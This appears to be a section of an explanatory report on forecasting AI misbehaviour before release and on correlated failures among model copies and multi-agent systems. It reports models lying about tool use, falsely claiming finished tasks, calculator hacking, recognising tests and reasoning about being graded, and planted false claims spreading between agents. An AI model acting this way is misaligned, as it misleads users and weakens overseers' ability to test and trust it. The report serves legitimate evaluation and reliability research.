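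Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the four models had produced extremist content on that test, so it couldn't show any change. In real conversations the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6. The simulation got the direction of all three changes right, perhaps with some luck, since its estimated rate for the last change rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one reply in a sample of 200,000.

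Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Forecast and observed rates also correlated strongly across behaviours, but any forecasts that reflected how much rarer extremism is than invented facts would correlate too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content. The researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results, and they don't treat the simulation's advantage as confirmed.

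The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed more. It was closer to the true rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. A developer can't use this to choose between the methods, because nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change. However, a forecast that rates will stay the same can never warn of an increase, so the simulation should be judged partly by how well it warns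 of large ones.

Five of the 20 behaviours more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

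The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and OpenAI would have learned from it before release that the behaviour was about to triple. The predicted increases for hate and extremism were too small, and the last two forecasts were in the wrong direction. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear.

### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Forecasts like this can fail because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated software differs from the real service.

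Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This ruled out the conversations as a cause, so any difference from the observed rate had to come from the software. The software was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

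The researchers suspect the trouble arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from that which serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. This explanation is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the published forecasts come from a version of the method that OpenAI no longer uses, so the corrected version needs its own check against real rates.

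The choice of which conversations to replay matters, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's own updates, such as changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

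### Whether models could tell

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. According to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded.

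| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Standard ability tests, such as sets of coding and mathematics problems, were also nearly always recognisable. The separate copy seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

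These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own past conversations. When developers use the method before a release, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote all the earlier replies, and it might notice the change in style.

Newer models may also be better at spotting tests. References to being tested appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. The outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened its tests of Astra.

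### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI says the simulation in its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 3 billion messages a day, a failure at that limit would occur 15,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues mention a once-in-10-million catastrophe, which a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest a form of importance sampling for such cases.

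Rare kinds of users appear in a replay in proportion to their numbers. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of 200,000 contains about 20 such messages. That is enough to reveal a model that usually responds badly to them, but probably not one that does so 2% of the time. The study also left out Temporary Chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may be especially likely to choose these settings when they discuss something painful, in which case the sample would contain fewer than 20.

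An audit can also miss new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues audited real conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 in 700,000. They assume that the audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence for this is a single retrospective success, in which a replay exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a relatively common behaviour.

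The simulation has the new model write only one reply, in a conversation that the old model has shaped, so it misses how the new model would affect the user over the next 50 messages. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, though failures that build up slowly might be an exception.

OpenAI also tests its models by having a simulated user hold whole conversations with them about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, while graders check every reply. GPT-5.4 outperformed earlier models in all of these conversations. Yet after its release, it encouraged emotional reliance in real conversations about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the real ones may have started talking about different things, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither method predicted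 the increase.

Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new ability. If a new model is the first that can book flights, no past conversation includes a user asking the model to change a booking and then disputing the charge. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after a large jump in capability.

Some graders need to read the model's reasoning, because a reply alone may not show whether the model knew its claim was false. That reasoning is becoming harder to use. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind deployment simulation, told Transformer he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

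### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may take hundreds of steps that read or change files and websites. Those files have usually changed by the time of the replay. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

For internal coding work, OpenAI therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks from its own staff, originally carried out by GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The simulator had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, as well as read-only access to network services.

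Another copy of GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated version of the same work and tried to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. The forecast was that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved after its release.

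OpenAI later replayed staff coding tasks before releasing Astra. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

### What outsiders can do

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

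That is a surprisingly small loss for conversations two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. An outside researcher could therefore have come across it, but would have needed to see what the model did with its tools to recognise it. Companies usually hide their models' reasoning from outsiders, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

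Replaying public chats predicts agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, much less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviours than for the others, though a few extreme misses may account for much of the difference. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

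The same conversations can be used to compare models from different companies, which can't replay one another's private data. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four developers. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in simulated conversations, and the two rankings were almost identical. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also predicts serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as inventing facts largely determine both rankings and neither is much evidence about the rare failures Petri is meant to find.

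## Errors that identical copies make together

Replaying past conversations can predict how often a model will fail, but not whether the failures will come one at a time or all at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model to process invoices, and each copy breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about one breaks down on an average day, and the chance that all 1,000 break down on a given day is one in $10^{3000}$. If every breakdown has a cause that all the copies share, they all break down together on one day in 1,000 and run without failure on the other 999. Either way the average is one breakdown a day, and a test of one copy would measure the same failure rate.

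Engineers call the second pattern common-cause failure, and even a small amount of it matters. If only one in 100 of each copy's breakdowns has a shared cause, all the copies stop together on about one day in 100,000. A calculation that assumes independent failures implies that this will never happen. A company that keeps some copies as backups for the others would have no working backup on that day.

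### What copies share and what separates them

Copies share their weights and often their standing instructions, and the provider may update them all at once. Some triggers also reach every copy at about the same time, such as an unusual date or an email that a supplier sends to all its customers.

Suppose a supplier's email gives a payment deadline as 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the model has a 90% chance of reading it as 4 March. If all 1,000 copies read the email, about 900 will get the date wrong. The other 100 will get it right only because sampling is random, and at a temperature of zero practically all 1,000 would make the error. Sampling therefore makes copies behave differently only when the probability of eliciting the error is well away from both 0 and 1.

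Different contexts usually make the copies' behavior differ more. On an ordinary day each copy reads different invoices, so a confusing invoice causes an error in only one copy.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model fails on input $x$, with an average of $\bar p$ over all inputs. If two copies receive the same randomly chosen input, the chance that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p(x)).$$

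If the average risk is one in 1,000 and every input carries exactly that risk, the variance is zero and both copies fail one time in a million. If instead one input in 1,000 always causes a failure and the others never do, both copies fail one time in 1,000, and the second copy is useless as a check on the first.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to pairs of different systems, such as a model that writes code and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between those rates across tasks, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same tasks. Ghanem lists several possible causes of positive covariance, including shared training data, a common ancestor model and the same surrounding software. Systems at two unrelated companies can therefore have the same blind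 spot if the companies license the same model or train on the same public text.

### When a majority vote helps

A common safeguard is to have several reviewers judge each case and take the majority view. Suppose five reviewers each err 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them err on the same case is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

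If the five reviewers always give the same answer, their majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single reviewer, and the company has paid for four more that don't reduce errors.

Copies of a model will usually fall between these extremes, because some cases are harder for the model than others. Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that each copy errs on 5% of its attempts at ordinary cases and 55% of its attempts at hard ones, with errors on any given case independent between copies. Each copy still errs 10% of the time overall, but a majority of five errs about 6% of the time, seven times as often as it would if every case carried the same 10% risk of error.

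Adding more copies raises the majority's error rate, from about 8.4% with 101 copies to 10% with 1,001, which is no better than a single copy. A large vote almost always gets the ordinary cases right and the hard cases wrong, because most copies are wrong on the hard cases.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Shared errors can also lower the quality of decisions even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own managers' ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is identical for every buyer. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking.

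The theorem says that, under two conditions, there is always a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to buy whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither bought it. Here is an example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. The rankings contain random mistakes, which follow the Mallows model: each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the managers and 2.15 for the algorithm, the managers put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

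| | Other firm uses its managers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its managers | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and get 1.233 each. They would have got 1.241 each by keeping their managers. Both firms miss the best candidate when the shared ranking puts that person last, which happens 12.9% of the time. With two separate rankings, they both miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time, because the second firm evaluates the candidates independently.

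The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second choice. The firm hiring second then gains from having its own ranking. The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of ranking errors don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking has no effect, and in another model, sharing an equally accurate ranking is better than having separate ones when there are 15 candidates.

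The harm also occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy falls within a limited range. In the example, the algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm would benefit both firms, and they wouldn't both choose a less accurate one. The loss is also small, at 0.7% here. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case, and in an example with three firms the average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They can construct cases in which the firms end up with a net loss, but the theorem doesn't show that such cases are common.

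### Refused everywhere

The firms' total says nothing about which candidates lose. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study outcome homogenisation, in which particular people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. If $k$ systems have failure rates $f_1, \dots, f_k$, the researchers measure it as

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}.$$

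$H$ is the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so independent failures give a value of 1. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten excellent candidates and three companies, each of which wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers and $H$ is 25. If each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least two offers and $H$ is 0. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

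Toups and colleagues also examined nine commercial systems that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text between 2020 and 2022. On one set of 2,000 voice recordings, the three speech systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. The same pattern appeared in all 11 datasets.

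Some of this overlap may come from cases that are hard for anyone, and Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for difficulty. People also fail on the same cases. On one set of skin images, dermatologists' judgements were more alike than those of the AI models, although only the models' judgements became more alike on images of darker skin.

Bommasani and colleagues suspected that systems with shared components would be more likely to fail the same people. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. In hiring, companies may share a whole product. By 2021, 700 companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, used the screening firm HireVue, though a vendor can adjust its system for each client.

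### How alike different models' errors are

A company that worries about shared errors might use models from several developers, but these models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

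| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models may also agree partly because the questions they still get wrong have the most tempting wrong answers, or mistakes in the answer key. But shared errors have practical effects whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. The overrating was especially large for models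 from its own developer.

The researchers also simulated hiring with 20 models and real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different models, around 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

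Kim and colleagues explained part of the similarity by who made the models and how. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked instead at the text that models write. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, as in a zip file. If two answers share patterns, a compressed file of both is not much larger than a compressed file of one. The researchers also randomly reordered the bytes of each answer to get a baseline that reflected only how often each byte occurred. They used the difference from that baseline to measure how differently two models write.

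They then gave the models ten unrelated tests and counted how often pairs chose the same wrong answer, correcting for how likely the other models were to choose it. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten tests. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Similarity in meaning alone did not clearly predict shared errors.

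How alike two models write predicts how often they share errors, but only weakly, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. A company could use it to shortlist models but would still have to measure how often they fail together on its own tasks. Even the fifth of pairs that wrote most differently shared errors more often than chance, though about half as often as the fifth that wrote most alike.

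### Programs written from the same specification

Software engineers have long had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, hoping the versions would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every version on a million random inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

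*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an initial set of 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

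Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), that circle has a radius of 13, but the points fit inside a circle of radius 5. The mistake appeared in programs from different developers and in different languages.

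Ron and colleagues also tried every possible vote among three of the programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, and they consider this strong evidence that voting is useful. The published counts suggest that about 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its programs come from this group. That is true of 31% of the possible votes, and 31% of 419 is about 130, close to the reported average.

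The counts also suggest that much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures. Without it, a single program would average about 173 failures and a vote of three about 136. Voting still helps, but offers little protection against the mistake that many programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models, most of them fairly small, wrote programs in five languages for 224 competition problems. After the researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, 88% of solutions were fully correct in the average they use, and voting among five raised this to 91%. They compared the gain with what independent failures would have produced:

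| Source of the programs | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 27% | 24% |
| Two or more models | 44% | 44% |

Sampling randomness only slightly reduced the overlap in failures between copies of one model. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution also did little to reduce it. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup would be most useful.

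Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The difference may come from the tasks, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong, while a program can fail in many. Strong models also avoided some simple mistakes that weaker models shared, such as using a slow method that ran out of time on large inputs.

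### Whether shared errors reach people

If people rely on the same few models for advice, their judgements could become more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already settled. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

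That figure overstates how much the models share biases, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing might always give probabilities near 50%, with independent random variations of about ten percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, no clear influence from the models remained. The estimated effect was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), so people moved at most about 7% of the way towards the models' forecasts.

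This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. Most importantly, Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, so we can't learn much from the result about a period in which a billion people use it.

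### The case for a single model

Relying on one model also has advantages, the most obvious being that a company can test it more thoroughly on the same budget. If a company can afford three million test responses and finds no failures in one model, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that model's per-query risk at one in a million. If it divides the same tests among five models, the limit for each is five in a million. Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%.

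One correction can also reach every user of a shared model. With several models, each developer has to find and fix the error separately. Toups and colleagues found that such fixes rarely help the people whom every system fails. When one of the three commercial systems for a task improved, only about 10% of the errors it corrected were cases that both other systems also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's system once corrected 303 errors, but none were cases that both other systems had also got wrong.

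A shared model can even help applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm could hire only one person, so a shared model didn't reduce the number of jobs. The strongest applicants got offers from many firms and could choose. On average, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better than when firms used different models. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

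The firms' results depended on the models' accuracy as well as their diversity. Firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best when each used a recent model from one of several developers. The recent models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but the recent models were more accurate.

### Making errors differ

The easiest remedy is to update the copies in stages. If a provider gives an update to ten of its 1,000 copies first, a fault that appears immediately stops ten copies instead of all of them. This doesn't help with a weakness already in the weights, or with a fault that appears only on a particular date months later.

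Using two providers makes a complete stoppage much rarer, provided that their models fail for different reasons. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of each model, and each model fails completely on one day in 1,000. If the models fail independently, all the copies stop on only one day in a million, but half of them stop on about two days in 1,000. The average number of failed copies doesn't change. The company gains if a complete stoppage is much more than twice as bad as losing half its copies, as it might be for a hospital or a payment network. For a service that only answers routine questions, a second provider may not be worth the extra cost.

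Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer could instead train several accurate models on the same data so that they rarely all fail the same person. Their answer depends on why a model gets that person wrong. Sometimes the error comes from random choices made during training, and training again with new random choices can correct it. If each training run has an independent 20% chance of producing a model that gets that person wrong, the chance that three runs all do so is 0.8%.

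Retraining provably works in this way if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices it almost always produces the same model from different samples of data. With such a method, errors come mostly from the random choices, which the developer can change. This would be expensive for a large language model, because the developer would have to train it several times with a replicable method.

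In other cases the error comes from the data, and retraining on the same data doesn't help. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the training data contain 10,000 randomly chosen records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records come from the group. If none do, every model trained on them may reject the group's members. To bring that chance below 1%, the developer needs about 46,000 records, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 23,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this kind of increase in the worst case.

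Ghanem recommends adding checks that don't come from a trained model. A fixed spending limit, for example, is unlikely to share the model's blind spots, but it catches only the errors that its author anticipated.

When one model checks another's work, Ghanem suggests measuring the checker's independence by comparing how often it misses flaws in that work with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the flaws in the other model's work and 10% of those from the unrelated source, mistakes get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two models erred independently. A human checker who reads the checking model's verdict first may also lose independence.

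Using fixed rules or different models can't resolve an ambiguity in the specification. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs failed because the specification didn't make clear which of two angles to compare with a limit. Comparing either angle gives the same result in exact arithmetic, but the results can differ once the computer allows for rounding. A vote would only show which reading was more popular, so someone has to decide which one is intended.

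## Errors and beliefs that spread between agents

Copies of a model can fail together without communicating, because they share weights. Agents that exchange messages can also pass on errors, so one agent's mistake can end up in the work of many. How far a mistake spreads depends on how the agents are connected, and testing one copy doesn't measure this spread.

### Errors in a chain

Suppose 20 agents work on a document in turn, and each adds an error 2% of the time. If the errors are independent and no agent corrects them, the aggregate-risk formula, with agents in place of queries, gives the chance that the result is wrong:

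$$1-(1-0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

A chain of 100 agents, each 98% reliable when tested alone, would be wrong 87% of the time. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a group of $n$ agents that make independent errors fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. In this example, the group fails about 43 times as often.

A checker that catches 80% of errors lowers each agent's effective rate to 0.4% and the chance of a wrong result to 7.7%. Agents may also correct errors they inherit. If each agent repairs an inherited error 10% of the time, and $w_t$ is the chance that the document is wrong after $t$ agents, then

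$$w_{t+1} = 0.9\,w_t + 0.02\,(1-w_t).$$

Suppose a correct message passes along a chain of agents, and each agent has a 2% chance of introducing an error if the message is correct and a 10% chance of repairing it if it is wrong. After 20 agents, the chance that the message is wrong is 15%, and it never exceeds 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 17%, however long the chain. Without any repair, it approaches 100% as the chain grows, so in a long chain it matters a great deal whether agents ever question what they receive.

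### When an error dies out

In a chain each agent passes its work to one other. In a group, an agent can send the same false statement to many. Suppose each affected agent contacts $k$ others and convinces each with probability $q$. It convinces $kq$ agents on average, those convince $(kq)^2$, and so on. If $kq$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

$$1 + kq + (kq)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-kq}.$$

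If $kq$ is above 1, the numbers grow until few unaffected agents remain. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold is ten contacts:

| | 5 contacts | 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents convinced by each affected agent, on average | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected number convinced in the tenth generation | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| Chance that the error dies out by itself | 100% | 18% |

The agent is the same in both columns. It is harmless among five contacts and dangerous among 20, and a tester who studied it alone or in a pair would see no difference. The last row also matters for testing, because nearly one trial in five with 20 contacts would end harmlessly by luck. (The table assumes a large group in which every contact is new, so in a group of 30 agents the growth would stop early.)

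Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a similar model to teams of language-model agents that work in rounds and reread one another's messages. In each round, an affected agent convinces a given reader with probability $\beta$, and an agent that holds the error drops it with probability $\delta$. While few agents are affected, the error grows if

$$\beta\rho > \delta,$$

where $\rho$ measures how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who reads whom). If every agent reads $d$ others, $\rho$ equals $d$. An agent holds the error for $1/\delta$ rounds on average, so it convinces about $\beta d/\delta$ others, which plays the role of $kq$.

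The researchers planted a false claim in teams with four different structures, and by the end between 82% and 100% of the agents had adopted it. The fitted values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and those of $\delta$ from 0 to 0.025. Even in the team with the lowest $\beta$, the left side would be about 15 times the right if each agent read only one other. The low values of $\delta$ are the more troubling result because they mean that agents almost never gave up the claim once they had accepted it.

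These figures are for errors that the experimenters chose and planted, and an agent's own errors may be easier to notice. The threshold is also of little use for a strictly one-way chain, where $\rho$ is zero because no message comes back, but an error can still travel to the end. Xie and colleagues also built a filter that traces claims back through the messages, and it prevented the error from taking over in at least 89% of runs.

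### Biases that appear only in groups

Conventions can spread between agents as well as errors. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how groups of 24 copies of a model settle on a name. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention a larger group.

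Groups running three of the four models agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, and so did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on "A", which single agents already preferred. When they chose from ten letters that didn't include "A", individual agents running Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference on their first move, but their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

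The researchers traced the cause in games with only two letters. In one game, with the letters M and Q, an agent that matched its partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Agents treated the two letters alike in these cases. But after one pair of failures, they chose M 85% of the time, while after the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore matched on M slightly more often, each match reinforced that choice, and the group settled on M.

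So the bias did exist in single agents, but only in how they responded to certain histories. A tester could find it in one copy by supplying those histories, but the number of possible histories makes this difficult. With ten letters, each interaction has 100 possible outcomes, so five remembered interactions allow ten billion histories, and only observing the group shows which ones come up.

The researchers could also overturn a settled convention by adding enough agents that always used the other letter. The whole group then switched, and fewer such agents were needed when the group had settled on the weaker letter. Choosing a letter is harmless, and these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment doesn't show that current agents would adopt a harmful practice this way. But it illustrates why finding no preference in agents' first responses can't rule out a preference in the group.

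### Whether team structure multiplies errors

Companies often split a task among agents, hoping the agents will catch one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with equal computing budgets. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicate, and software joins their answers together. "Centralized" teams have a lead agent that assigns and reviews the work. In the other two kinds, agents talk to one another; one kind has a lead agent and the other doesn't.

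The paper's best-known figures are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These factors estimate, from the text the agents produce, how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of wrong answers, which could not exceed 4 under the limit above because the teams had at most four agents. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for efficiency and other features of the teams, the amplification factor had no significant relation to performance (p = 0.66).

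The effect of using a team depended heavily on the kind of task. Centralized teams solved 63% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 35% for one agent, because several agents could research different parts of a question at once. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. Teams of independent agents succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 57% for the single agent. One team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, though only the crafting agent was needed. Across all tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

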